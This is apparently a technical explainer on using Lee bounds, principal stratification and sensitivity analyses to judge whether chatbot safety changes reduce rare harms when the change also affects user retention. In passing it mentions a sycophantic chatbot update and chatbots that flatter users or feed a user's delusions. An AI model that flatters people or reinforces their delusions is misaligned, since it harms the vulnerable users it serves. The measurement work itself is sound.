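A larger test wouldn't solve the problem. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) simulated samples of 100,000 people in which about half the outcomes were missing. Lee's bounds consistently contained the true effect but included zero in every sample. A method by Honoré and Hu gave much tighter bounds, but they never contained the true effect because the method relied on a wrong model of whose outcomes were missing.

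Development Impact warns that the bounds depend on the size of the retention gap. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by showing that the gap isn't statistically significant. With a million users per arm, the standard error of the gap is about 0.06 points, so a gap of 0.07 points would not be significant. Even if the company saw exactly equal retention in the two arms, it couldn't rule out a true gap larger than the limit.

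Small retention gaps also make it easier to trim the wrong arm. Suppose the change lowers retention by 0.08 points, slightly more than the limit. In about 8% of tests of this size, the treated arm would still retain more users by chance. The company would then trim the treated arm and could wrongly conclude that the data showed the direction of the effect.

Lee notes that the usual formulas for sampling error may be inaccurate when the trimming share is close to zero. To be cautious, he suggests calculating one confidence interval with trimming and one without, then reporting a range that covers both. This advice is especially relevant here because, when a safety change drives people away, the bounds can show that it reduced a rare harm only if the trimming share is close to zero.

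### When the safer version keeps people

The result is very different if the safer version retains more people. Suppose 78% of control users and 80% of treated users stay, and the harm rates are still 0.15% and 0.06%. The company now assumes that the change drove nobody away, and it trims 2.5% of the treated stayers.

If the surplus stayers include all the harmed people in the treated arm, the always-stayers' harm rate under the changed version is zero. If they include none, the rate rises from 0.06% to 0.0615%. The control rate stays at 0.15%, so the effect is between −0.150 and −0.088 percentage points. The whole range is below zero, so if the company's assumption is correct, the change reduced harm among always-stayers.

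When harm is rare, removing harmed people from a group can eliminate its recorded harm, but removing unharmed people barely raises its harm rate. If the company trims the arm with the higher harm rate, the bounds therefore don't show whether the safety change raised or lowered harm, but they usually do if it trims the arm with the lower rate.

When the change keeps people, the condition for showing a reduction is

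p < 1 − h1 / h0

When the change makes more people stay, whether the bounds rule out zero effect depends on the relative fall in harm, not on how rare harm is. For a 60% fall, they rule it out as long as the trimming share is below 60%, compared with a limit of 0.09% when the change drives people away. Even with a share of 23%, the largest on Chai, the effect would be between −0.150 and −0.072 percentage points.

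The same reasoning applies to changes that appear to increase harm. The table uses harm rates of 0.15% and 0.06% and a trimming share of 2.5% throughout.

| | The change drives people away | The change keeps people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm among stayers falls from 0.15% to 0.06% | −0.094 to +0.060 points: direction unknown | −0.150 to −0.088 points: harm fell |
| Harm among stayers rises from 0.06% to 0.15% | +0.088 to +0.150 points: harm rose | −0.060 to +0.094 points: direction unknown |

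People seem to use flattering chatbots more and may use safer ones less. If so, the bounds usually can't confirm that a safety change reduced a rare harm or that a flattering update increased one. They probably couldn't have confirmed an increase in OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because users came back to HH more often. Wide bounds would not have been evidence that the update was safe.

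The favourable cell could apply to a companion app that removes needy or coercive goodbye messages, if users who dislike them then stay longer. The company would need to confirm the higher retention in its own test.

### Confidence intervals for a range

The bounds so far ignore sampling error, which is small in a test with a million users per arm. The standard error of the control harm rate is about 0.004 percentage points, and the range for the effect is about 36 times as large.

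Sampling error matters more in a small trial. With 1,000 people per arm and the same retention, the company would expect 1.2 harmed people among the control stayers and about 0.5 among the treated stayers. It would have a 30% chance of seeing no harm in the control arm. The standard error of the control rate would be about 0.14 percentage points, nearly as large as the width of the bounds.

The company would need roughly 20,000 stayers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting even the raw difference between stayers. A trial of 1,000 people is too small to detect it reliably. With a million people, the company could measure the difference precisely but still couldn't tell what caused it.

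The company can report both kinds of uncertainty by putting a confidence interval around the bounds. The older approach extends each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives at least a 95% chance of covering the whole range of possible effects. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that researchers may care more about covering the true effect than the whole range.

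A confidence interval that only has to cover the true effect can be narrower than one that has to cover the whole range. If the range is wide compared with the sampling error, the true effect can be close to only one end. When it is near the upper end, the estimated lower end almost certainly won't lie above it. The company can then allow the full 5% risk of error at the nearer end, and extend each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. As Stoye (2007) puts it in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, a 90% interval for the range is a 95% interval for the true value.

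Lee reports both kinds of interval for Job Corps but prefers this narrower one because he wants to know the effect of the programme. The choice hardly matters in the running example, where the interval for the whole range runs from −0.104 to +0.065 points and the interval for the true effect runs from −0.102 to +0.065.

The smaller multiplier fails when the bounds are close together. If the range shrinks to a single point, the estimate can be too high or too low, and an interval using 1.645 covers the truth only 90% of the time. It would also be odd for an interval to narrow because a few outcomes went missing. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier depend on the width of the range. It is 1.96 for a single point, about 1.77 when the range is half a standard error wide, and close to 1.645 once the range is two standard errors wide.

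Stoye found that Imbens and Manski's proof relies on an unstated condition that when the true range has no width, the estimated range must have almost none. This holds in their main example, a missing-data problem, because if nobody ever leaves, no sample will contain a leaver. But the width of Lee's range depends on the difference in retention between two arms. Even if true retention is identical, chance will usually produce a small difference in the sample, so the condition fails.

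Stoye's more general interval treats the estimated width as zero when it is small enough, which makes the interval more cautious in those cases. The cut-off has to be larger than the sampling error in the width. With a million users per arm and a trimming share near zero, that error is about 0.07 points, so the extra caution can matter at the very small retention gaps where the bounds could show a fall in a rare harm.

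### When the harm counts are wrong

The calculations also assume that the company knows which stayers came to harm. In practice, an AI classifier would probably flag conversations that seem harmful. Two figures describe its errors: sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmed users it flags, and specificity is the share of unharmed users it does not flag.

Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% in both arms. In the control arm, it flags 0.120% of stayers correctly and 0.100% wrongly, for a total of 0.220%. In the treated arm, it flags 0.048% correctly and 0.100% wrongly, for a total of 0.148%. The true harm rate falls by 60%, but the flagged rate falls by only 33%.

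The false positives cause the shrinkage. Missed cases alone would lower both rates in the same proportion, leaving the 60% unchanged but making the absolute fall smaller. The smaller fall would make it harder to meet the condition for showing a reduction when the change drives people away.

OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote to its figures on distressed users. It accepts some false positives, and so lower precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe), to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the example above, 55% of flagged control users came to harm, compared with 32% of flagged treated users. The classifier is equally accurate in both arms, but a flag is less likely to be correct in the treated arm because harm is rarer there.

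Applying Lee's formula directly to the flagged rates gives a range from −0.078 to +0.148 points. The upper end is more than twice as high as before because it equals the treated arm's flagged rate, and two-thirds of that arm's flags are wrong.

If the company knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

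true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the control arm, this correction turns the measured harm rate of 0.220% back into 0.15%. But if the company wrongly assumed that specificity was 99.95%, it would calculate a 42% fall in harm instead of 60%. If it assumed 99.8%, it would get a negative harm rate in the treated arm. To estimate a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points, it would have to check about 380,000 randomly chosen unharmed users.

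The fall in percentage points is much less sensitive to this mistake. If both arms have the same specificity, their false positives nearly cancel in the subtraction, and all three assumed values give a fall of about 0.09 points.

Low sensitivity can also be a serious problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked customer transactions in a working system and caught only about a fifth of the types of fault. In one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about how common faults are.

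A safety change may also alter the classifier's errors, because it alters the text the classifier reads. Suppose the change does not reduce harm, but its gentler wording lowers the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.03%. The company would see almost the same flagged rates as after a true 60% fall in harm. If the new replies instead mentioned suicide hotlines so often that the false-positive rate doubled to 0.2%, a true 60% fall in harm would look like a 13% rise.

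Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found signs of this problem when AI models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer judged whether each answer made an unsupported claim. It had a high overall F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. Each prompt had only 48 answers, so chance could explain much of that spread.

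A comparison of 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. According to the scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. A second AI rater put the increase at 2.3 points, which wasn't clearly different from zero. The second rater could also be wrong, but the gap shows how much a comparison can depend on who or what labels the cases.

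It's therefore risky to measure the classifier's errors on the old version and assume they apply to the new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on two AI models answering biology questions. An AI judge graded one model much more accurately than the other, and correcting both scores with shared error rates could rank the wrong model higher with high confidence.

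A classifier's measured error rates also depend on the sample used to check it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that a model's error rates on deliberately difficult cases don't represent ordinary traffic, and the same can be true of a classifier's. In Crayton's study, the scorer's precision on neutral prompts was 67% in a sample weighted towards hard cases and 96% in a balanced one.

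The clinicians who reviewed responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so even human experts are an imperfect standard.

False flags also accumulate over the length of the test, so a specificity of 99.9% per user is much harder to achieve than 99.9% per conversation. If each harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, someone who has 20 conversations in a month has a 2.0% chance of at least one. With 18 conversations, the chance is 1.8%. A change that only led people to chat a little less could therefore lower the flagged rate by 0.2 points, more than twice the true fall in the running example, even if no one left and no replies became safer.

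## What if the change drives some users away and keeps others?

Lee's bounds rely on monotonicity, the assumption that the change affects retention in only one direction. If the change drives some users away and keeps others, the two effects offset each other in the retention figures, so the company trims too few people and may even trim nobody.

### Why a safety change might do both

A less flattering chatbot could lose people who had grown attached to the old one and keep people whom the flattery would have put off. Evidence from users gives some support to both reactions. A safety change can also keep a user by preventing a crisis. For example, if the current version would feed someone's delusions until their family took away the laptop, that person may still be chatting under the safer version when the company measures harm. They may be one of the change's biggest successes, but the effect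 on always-stayers excludes them because they would have stopped using the current version.

Lee describes a similar possibility in Job Corps. Its job-search counselling might help some people into work while persuading others to continue their education, which would take them out of the labour force.

The direction is clearer when a company bans a whole class of users. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to people under 18, the ban could not have caused any of them to stay, so monotonicity holds for them by design. The company would still have to assume that the ban didn't retain any adults who would otherwise have left, such as people who prefer an app without teenagers. The always-stayers would also include almost no teenagers, so the company would learn very little from the bounds about the people it wanted to protect.

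### A shift that the retention figures hide

In this invented case, the change has no effect on anyone's risk. Each arm has 1,000,000 users, and 80% of them stay in both arms.

| Group | Users per arm | Harm rate under either version | Harmed control stayers | Harmed treated stayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-stayers | 750,000 | 0.02% | 150 | 150 |
| Driven away | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | None present |
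| Kept | 50,000 | 0% | None present | 0 |
| Never-stayers | 150,000 | Any | None present | None present |

The company sees 1,150 harmed people among 800,000 control stayers and 150 among 800,000 treated stayers. The harm rate is 87% lower among treated stayers, although the change protected nobody.

Lee's trimming share is zero because retention is equal, so the lower and upper bounds are both a fall of 0.125 percentage points, although the true effect on always-stayers is zero. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.134 to −0.116, also excludes the true effect. In the first invented case, the company could detect the problem by counting the stayers in each arm, but here the counts are equal.

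Lee sets aside the Job Corps participants who missed interviews because retention was nearly equal in the two groups. At week 90, 82.2% of the control group had complete records, and the treated group's rate was only 0.3 points lower. He takes this as a sign of little bias if monotonicity holds. But the programme could have caused some people to miss interviews and a similar number to attend them, which would also leave the rates nearly equal.

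### Bounds without monotonicity

Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, derived bounds that hold even if a treatment drives some people away and keeps others who would have left without it. The method starts from the largest number of people the safety change could have driven away.

In the running example, that is 22% of users, the share who left the treated arm, and the most it could have kept is 20%, the share who left the control arm. At least 80 − 22 = 58% of users must therefore be always-stayers. With P0 and P1 for the shares of control and treated users who stayed, the largest possible trimming shares are

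control: (1 − P1) / P0 = 0.22 / 0.80 = 27.5%

treated: (1 − P0) / P1 = 0.20 / 0.78 = 25.6%

Trimming both arms by these amounts leaves 580,000 always-stayers per million users. They could include none, some or all of the 1,200 harmed control stayers, so their harm rate without the change is between 0 and 0.207%. They could likewise include any number of the 468 harmed treated stayers, so their harm rate with the change is between 0 and 0.081%. The effect is between −0.21 and +0.08 percentage points, a range nearly twice as wide as Lee's. In the hidden case, the same method gives −0.19 to +0.03 points, which correctly includes zero.

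Imai (2008) proved in *Sharp bounds on the causal effects in randomized experiments with "truncation-by-death"* that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. His proof also shows that the bounds widen as the share of always-stayers falls, so the company only needs to calculate them for the lowest possible share.

The method works only if the two staying rates add up to more than 100%. Lee gives an example in which 49% of one group's outcomes and 52% of the other's are missing. The staying rates are then 51% and 48%, so there may be no always-stayers. The treatment might have driven away everyone who would have stayed without it and kept only people who would otherwise have left. The stayers in the two arms would then be different types of people, and comparing them would not measure the treatment's effect on anyone.

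Job Corps fails this condition at week 90, when 46% of each group had jobs, because the two rates add up to less than 100%. Lee's narrowest bounds, a wage gain of 4.2% to 4.3%, therefore can't be computed without monotonicity. At week 208 the employment rates add up to 117.3%, which guarantees only that at least 17.3% of people were always-employed.

Imai also narrows the bounds by assuming that people who would survive under either treatment are healthier than those who would survive under only one. For a chatbot, this means assuming that always-stayers are at lower risk than the people the change drives away or keeps. The always-stayers' harm rate then can't exceed the overall rate among stayers in either arm, and the range in the running example shrinks to between −0.15 and +0.06 points. The assumption is plausible for the people driven away, but it may be wrong for those kept. Someone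 who stays because the chatbot has stopped flattering them might be at very low risk, as in the hidden case.

### How many people would it take?

The widest bounds allow for the extreme case where every control user who left would have stayed under the changed version. A company could instead assume a limit on the share of users who stay only because of the change, and see how the result varies with that limit. In the running example, if the change kept a share k of all users, it drove away k + 2%, and always-stayers make up 78% − k.

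With k at 5%, the change kept 50,000 people per million and drove away 70,000, leaving 730,000 always-stayers. Their harm rate is at most 1,200 / 730,000, or 0.164%, under the current version and at most 468 / 730,000, or 0.064%, under the changed one. Either rate could be zero, so the effect is between −0.164 and +0.064 percentage points.

The table applies the same calculation to the sleep example, where the harm is common, and to the hidden case.

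| Largest share of users kept | Running example | Sleep example | Hidden case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Lee's bounds) | −0.094 to +0.060 | −6.3 to −3.7 | −0.125 |
| 1% | −0.156 to +0.061 | −7.6 to −2.4 | −0.146 to +0.019 |
| 5% | −0.164 to +0.064 | −11.0 to +2.9 | −0.153 to +0.020 |
| 20% (the most possible) | −0.207 to +0.081 | −13.8 to +5.4 | −0.192 to +0.025 |

The bounds can show a reduction in harm only if the number of harmed stayers fell by more than the number of people the change drove away. In the worst case, everyone it drove away would have come to harm under the current version, and every harmed stayer in the treated group is an always-stayer. If the people driven away can account for the whole fall, the change may not have reduced harm among always-stayers.

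In the sleep example, the number of harmed stayers falls by 488 per 10,000 users. The retention gap already implies that the change drove away 200 people, so the conclusion that harm fell holds as long as the change kept fewer than 288 people who would otherwise have left, or about 2.9% of users. In the hidden case, the number falls by 1,000 per million. If the company allows for the change driving away one user in a thousand and keeping as many, it is no longer falsely certain that harm fell.

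If the change drives some users away, the most promising result for rare harms may not hold. When 78% of control users and 80% of treated users stayed, Lee's bounds showed that harm fell from 0.15% to 0.06% of stayers. Per million starting users, that is a drop from 1,170 harmed stayers to 480, or 690 fewer. If the change drove away more than 690 users per million, the bounds no longer show that it reduced harm. A company that removed needy goodbyes from its companion app would have to argue that almost no users left because they missed those goodbyes.

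### What the company can test

If a company states in advance that a change can only drive people away, higher retention in the treated arm would contradict that claim. Imai notes that monotonicity has this testable implication. But the test is no help if the company chooses the direction after seeing which arm retains more users. It would also miss a change that drives away as many users as it keeps from leaving, because retention would be equal in both arms.

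Lee proposes a second test for when retention is equal. Under monotonicity, the stayers in both arms are then all always-stayers, so any trait recorded before the experiment should differ between the arms only by chance. In the hidden case, people driven away make up one-sixteenth of control stayers, and people kept make up the same share of treated stayers. Suppose 60% of those driven away had praised the chatbot's warmth before the experiment, compared with 20% of those kept. The share of stayers who had praised it would then differ by 2.5 percentage points between the arms. With 800,000 stayers per arm, that is about 30 times the standard error, so the company would easily notice it.

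A smaller study could miss the same difference. Lee's comparison of workers' backgrounds at week 90 of Job Corps gave a p-value of 0.851, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least as large about 85% of the time. But only about 4,200 people in his sample had jobs that week. For a trait that half of them shared, a difference of 2.5 percentage points would be about 1.6 standard errors, and his test examined many traits at once. So the result is consistent with monotonicity but isn't strong evidence for it.

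When retention differs between the arms, the stayers' traits can differ even if monotonicity holds, so the company can compare retention within groups of users instead. If the safer version lowers retention in one group and raises it in another, by more than chance would explain, monotonicity has failed.

Both tests can detect only net movements among people with the same recorded traits. If the change drives away 5% of every group and keeps another 5% who would have left, retention doesn't change in any group, and the stayers' recorded traits match. A company's records may include age, country and hours of use, but not whether someone is in crisis or finds flattery insulting. Lee calls the assumption "fundamentally untestable" when no traits were recorded before treatment.

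### What went wrong in Job Corps

Semenova (2020), in *Generalized Lee Bounds*, tested monotonicity in Lee's Job Corps sample by checking whether the programme raised employment in some groups and lowered it in others. For each week, Semenova divided people into groups using a few of the 5,177 background variables from the interview at the start of the study, then tested whether the effect in any group was opposite to the overall effect by more than chance would explain.

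| Weeks after assignment | Average effect on employment | Groups with a significant effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| 60–89 | Negative | Recent welfare recipients; people with mid-range incomes and earnings |
| 117–152 | Positive | People who smoked marijuana a few times a month and said that getting away from their community was very important |
| 153–186 | Positive | People arrested within the previous 12 months |

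The groups differ from one period to the next, so some of these results may come from searching through many possible groups. But opposite effects are plausible, because people couldn't hold a job while enrolled and may have had better skills to offer employers once they finished. Semenova estimates that Job Corps raised the chance of employment for nearly half of applicants by the end of the second year and for three-quarters by the end of the fourth. That would leave a quarter whose chances it did not improve, even when its average effect was clearly positive.

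The failure matters most for Lee's week-90 estimate. When Semenova let the direction vary between groups but did not use people's traits to narrow the range, the wage effect was between −2.7% and +11.1%. Using those traits narrowed the range to between 4.0% and 4.6%, close to Lee's figure. Semenova's range was narrow for a different reason than Lee's, because people's backgrounds predicted much of the variation in jobs and wages. The gain is statistically significant only if a small number of the 5,177 variables account for nearly all of that variation.

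### Monotonicity within groups

Semenova's method replaces monotonicity with a weaker assumption, conditional monotonicity. The change must affect retention in the same direction for everyone with the same recorded traits, but that direction can differ between groups. The company trims the control arm in groups where the change reduces retention and the treated arm in groups where it raises retention. It then averages the results, weighting each group by its number of always-stayers.

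Suppose that before the test, the company in the hidden case had identified 100,000 users per arm as attached to the old version. Suppose also that these include all 50,000 users the change drives away, and that the other 900,000 include all 50,000 users it keeps.

| | Attached users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Control stayers | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| Treated stayers | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| Harmed control stayers | 1,010 | 140 |
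| Harmed treated stayers | 10 | 140 |
| Stayers to trim | 50,000 in the control arm | 50,000 in the treated arm |

The retention figures now show the problem. Half of the attached users leave, while retention among everyone else rises from 78% to 83%. Trimming the attached users in the control arm could remove all 1,010 harmed people or none, and trimming everyone else in the treated arm could remove all 140 or none.

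Across all 750,000 always-stayers, the effect is between −0.152 and +0.001 percentage points. The company still can't tell whether the change reduced harm, but these bounds replace an estimate that was precise but wrong. They also nearly rule out an increase, which the bounds for a 5% kept share did not do without the groups.

Conditional monotonicity becomes easier to believe as the company records more traits, but Semenova notes that nobody can test it once the groups use every available trait. The company could then miss a violation, such as some attached users staying because of the change. If a group responds in the unexpected direction, Semenova advises accepting what the data show, because forcing every group into the same direction would give narrower but less reliable bounds.

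### Allowing for a few exceptions

A company may believe that monotonicity holds for nearly all users but have no data on traits that would identify the exceptions. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* offers a weaker assumption, stochastic monotonicity, which allows a limited share of users to respond in the opposite direction.

The paper shows why this matters with an artificial example in which a treatment makes 30% of people appear in the data and 2.5% disappear from it, but has no effect on the people who would appear either way. Lee's bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46, so they exclude the true effect of zero. If the researcher instead assumes that the treatment makes at most 5% of the people who would appear without it disappear, the bounds widen to −0.04 and 1.53, which include zero.

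The paper also reanalyses a trial of an after-school programme called Mindspark. About 15% of the pupils who won places by lottery missed the final tests, compared with about 11% of those who lost. The original researchers assumed that any winner who took the tests would also have taken them if they had lost. This was reasonable, since the researchers had promised losers free access afterwards if they took the tests. But some losing families might have found other tutoring or forgotten about the tests.

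The gain in maths scores remained positive when the paper allowed for 5% of exceptions, but the result for Hindi was less secure. With an added assumption about the shape of the score distribution, the confidence interval for the gain in Hindi ran from 0.010 to 0.294. Allowing for 5% of exceptions widened it to −0.010 to 0.308, which includes zero.

Stochastic monotonicity requires the exceptions to have the same outcomes, on average, as the always-stayers. This might hold if people dropped out at random because of illness or a scheduling conflict. It fails in the hidden case, where the people driven away have a harm rate 100 times that of always-stayers. Even if the company allowed for exactly the right number of exceptions, the bounds on the effect would be −0.144 and −0.124 points, which exclude the true effect of zero.

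*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) models exceptions in which treatment kills a chosen share of the people who would survive without it. If that share is the same for people of every background, the estimated average background of the always-survivors doesn't change. Similarly, a chatbot company could describe its always-stayers correctly if the change drove away the same share of every kind of user, but not if it mainly drove away lonely users.

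### How different would the groups have to be?

Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, allow exceptions to differ from always-stayers but let the researcher limit how much. Their bounds have two settings. The first is an odds ratio that describes how closely staying under one version is linked to staying under the other:

(share of always-stayers × share of never-stayers) / (share driven away × share kept)

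An infinite odds ratio means that monotonicity holds, and a ratio of 1 means that staying under one version is unrelated to staying under the other. The hidden case has an odds ratio of 45, so the result can be completely misleading even when the two are strongly linked.

The second setting, the bounding factor, limits the ratio, in either direction, between the harm rate of always-stayers and that of the other people in the same set of stayers. A factor of 1 means the two rates are equal. As the factor grows without limit, the other groups can have any harm rate, and the bounds approach the worst-case bounds.

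The table applies the method to the running example. For each of several assumed shares of users kept, it gives the factor at which the range first includes zero.

| Share of users kept | Odds ratio | Smallest bounding factor at which the range includes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Infinite | 61 |
| 1% | 488 | 40 |
| 5% | 31 | 16 |
| 10% | 6 | 9 |

Under monotonicity, where the change keeps nobody who would otherwise have left, the people it drove away would have to be 61 times as likely to come to harm as always-stayers before the apparent benefit could disappear. If the change also kept 5% of users, a factor of 16 would be enough. The factor in the first invented case was about 27, so the benefit would remain under monotonicity but could disappear if the change also kept 5% of users.

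Chen and colleagues calculate what it would take for an unrecorded trait, such as being in crisis, to produce these factors. For a factor of 16, the trait would have to be at least 16 times as common in one group as in the other and raise the harm rate at least 16-fold, with one of those two figures at least 32. Those are large numbers for most traits, but the high-risk users in the first invented case meet these requirements because they were 27 times as common among the people driven away as among always-stayers and suffered all the harm.

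## What happens to the bounds over months of use?

The examples so far measure retention at a single date. A longer test gives the change more time to affect who stays, and even a small effect on weekly retention adds up over months.

### A small weekly gap compounds

Suppose that in each week of an invented test, 99% of the remaining control users stay on, compared with 98.5% of the remaining treated users. If the change only drives people away, the trimming share after t weeks is

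p = 1 − (0.985 / 0.99)^t

The last column of the table uses the sleep example, where 10% of control stayers and 4% of treated stayers come to harm, and assumes both rates stay the same every week.

| Week | Control users remaining | Treated users remaining | Trimming share | Lee's bounds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% | −6.1 to −5.5 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 94.1% | 2.0% | −6.2 to −4.2 |
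| 13 | 87.8% | 82.2% | 6.4% | −6.7 to +0.1 |
| 26 | 77.0% | 67.5% | 12.3% | −7.4 to +4.0 |
| 52 | 59.3% | 45.6% | 23.1% | −9.0 to +4.0 |

The company could show that the change reduced this common harm through week 12 but not after, even though the raw fall stays at 60% throughout. For the rare harm in the running example, the trimming share has to be below 0.09%, so the bounds would stop being informative on the second day.

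The retention gap peaks at about 15 percentage points around week 81, then narrows because users are leaving both arms. The narrowing can be falsely reassuring, because the trimming share keeps rising. From week 56, the two arms' staying rates add up to less than 100%, so the company can no longer calculate bounds without assuming monotonicity.

A steady weekly gap is a pessimistic assumption. If the change annoys some people once, so that the treated arm loses an extra 0.5% in the first week and then loses people at the same rate as the control arm, the trimming share stays at 0.5% for the rest of the test. A company can tell these cases apart by plotting the trimming share each week.

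### The always-stayers change too

The always-stayers at a given week are the people who would still be using the chatbot that week under either version. In the table, they make up 94.1% of users at week 4 and 67.5% at week 26. If nobody who leaves comes back, the week-26 group is the week-4 group minus 28% of its members.

The bounds at different weeks apply to different groups of users. Suppose the change lowers heavy users' risk of losing sleep by 8 percentage points and light users' risk by 2, at every week. At week 4, half of the always-stayers are heavy users and half are light users, so the average effect is −5 points. Of every 1,000 of these always-stayers, 200 heavy users and 500 light users are still always-stayers at week 26, and the average effect among them is −3.7 points. The average benefit is smaller because heavy users make up less of the group, even though the effect on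 each user is the same as before.

Combining the ranges from different weeks would also be a mistake. Keeping only the overlap between two valid ranges works when both cover the same quantity, but the ranges for weeks 4 and 26 cover different effects. They overlap between −6.2 and −4.2 points, which excludes the true week-26 effect of −3.7.

The company can follow one population by defining it in advance, for example as the people who would still be using the chatbot at week 26 under either version. It would then look back at how many of them were harmed in each earlier week. But it would have to trim 12.3% of the control arm's week-26 stayers for each of those weeks, so the early ranges would be about as wide as the final one.

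*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time*, published in September 2026, addresses the same problem in medical trials. In its simulation, the effect on always-survivors changes only modestly over time while the group becomes less and less like the patients who enrolled. An analyst who looked only at the effects would not notice. The paper recommends reporting, at each date, how far the always-survivors differ from everyone enrolled. One measure is the standardised mean difference, which for any trait is

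(average among everyone enrolled − average among always-survivors) / standard deviation among everyone enrolled

The paper applies this to 2,082 people from trials of treatments for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Through six months, no trait differed by more than 0.04 standard deviations. By twelve months, when 9.8% of participants had died, the always-survivors breathed better (by 0.17 standard deviations) and were younger (by 0.12). Statisticians often treat 0.1 or 0.2 as the threshold for a moderate difference, so the group had changed only a little.

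Those thresholds would be dangerous in a chatbot safety test. In the first invented case, high-risk users were 1% of everyone assigned and about 0.6% of always-stayers. The standardised difference is only 0.04, although 40% of the high-risk users had left. It would be 0.10 if all of them had left. The company should report what share of a rare group remains.

### Three ways to count harm over time

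A company running a six-month test could count harm in the final week among the people still present, harm at any time among people present throughout, or harm per user-week. These measures can give different answers even if nobody leaves. In the next invented example, 0.15% of control users come to harm each week, and the change cuts that to 0.05% for 13 weeks and then stops working.

| Measure over 26 weeks | If different people come to harm each week | If the same people come to harm repeatedly |
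|---|---|---|
| Harm in week 26 | No change | No change |
| People harmed at least once | Down 33% | No change |
| Harm per user-week | Down 33% | Down 33% |

The first measure suits a company that wants to know whether the change still works, and the second suits a company that cares how many people it has harmed. The third counts repeated harm, but it can still be misleading when one arm loses users faster than the other.

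Counting harm over the whole test also makes it less rare, but this doesn't solve the problem with Lee's bounds, because the trimming share grows faster than the fall in harm. Suppose the weekly rates are 0.15% and 0.06%, different people come to harm each week, and harm doesn't affect who leaves. After 26 weeks, 3.9% of the control users who stayed throughout have come to harm, compared with about 1.6% of the treated users. To show a reduction, the trimming share must now be below 2.4%, which is much easier to meet than the limit of 0.09% for a single week. With the steady weekly gap, though, the trimming share has reached 12.3%. Each extra week adds about 0.09 points to the fall in harm and about 0.5 points to the trimming share.

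Following users for longer does help if the change drives people away only in the first week. The trimming share then stays at 0.5%, and the accumulated fall in harm exceeds it from week 6. By week 26 the bounds run from −2.4 to −1.9 points, so the company could show that the change reduced a rare harm even though it also drove people away.

That result depends on new people being harmed each week. If the same 0.15% of users were harmed repeatedly, the number harmed at least once would hardly grow. The measure also leaves out anyone who was harmed in week 3 and quit in week 4, even though the company has a record of that harm. If harm often makes people leave, both arms will look safer than they were.

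### When the retention curves cross

A change can reduce retention at first and raise it later. Similarly, in Lee's sample, the Job Corps programme lowered employment in the first half of the four-year follow-up and raised it in the second.

Such a reversal doesn't contradict monotonicity, because the assumption applies to each date separately. The programme could have kept someone out of work in week 45 and helped the same person into work in week 208. But for monotonicity to hold around the crossing point, the negative effect would have to end for everyone before the positive one began for anyone. If some people finished training in week 80 and others in week 100, then in week 90 the programme would be helping the first group and holding back the second. Semenova found opposite effects in some groups both before and after the crossing, which fits this pattern.

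Monotonicity is even harder to defend in a chatbot test after the retention curves cross, because people who quit may never return. Suppose 96% of control users and 94% of treated users remain at week 4, but 77% and 79% remain at week 26. Trimming the treated arm at week 26 requires assuming that everyone who would still use the old version at that date would also still use the new one. But by week 4 the change had already driven away at least 2% of users. If they don't return, the assumption holds only if all of them would have quit the old version by week 26 anyway.

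In the control arm, about a fifth of the people present at week 4 leave by week 26. If the people the change drove away would otherwise have left at the same rate, then at week 26 1.6% of all users (16,000 per million) are missing because of the change, and 3.6% are still present because of it. In the earlier example where the safer version retained more users, driving away 690 per million was enough to undo the finding that it reduced a rare harm.

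*Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* offers a way to let monotonicity fail by different amounts at different dates, using a sensitivity function:

ρ(X, t) = P(S_t(1) = 0 | S_t(0) = 1, X)

This is the share of people with background X who would be alive at time t without the treatment but dead with it. Nobody can observe the function, and specifying it for every background and date would be impractical. The paper therefore asks researchers to choose only its average at each date, ρ̄, and its standard deviation across backgrounds, σ. The error in the estimated average of any trait among always-survivors is then at most

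σ × (standard deviation of the trait among people who would survive without the treatment) / (1 − ρ̄)

In one simulation, violations grow over time until the treatment kills about 14% of those who would otherwise survive, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The average bounds begin to include the truth once the researcher allows for a standard deviation that large. In the ALS data at twelve months, with ρ̄ at 5%, the four largest differences between always-survivors and everyone enrolled kept their direction for any σ up to 0.10. With sampling error included, only the difference in breathing was clear across that range.

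If a change mainly drives people away, a chatbot company would reverse the roles of the arms, so that ρ is the share of people staying under the changed version who would have left under the current one. The bounds can still be wide for high-risk status, the trait that matters most. If 0.6% of treated stayers are high-risk, and both ρ̄ and σ are 0.05, the high-risk share among always-stayers could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.0%.

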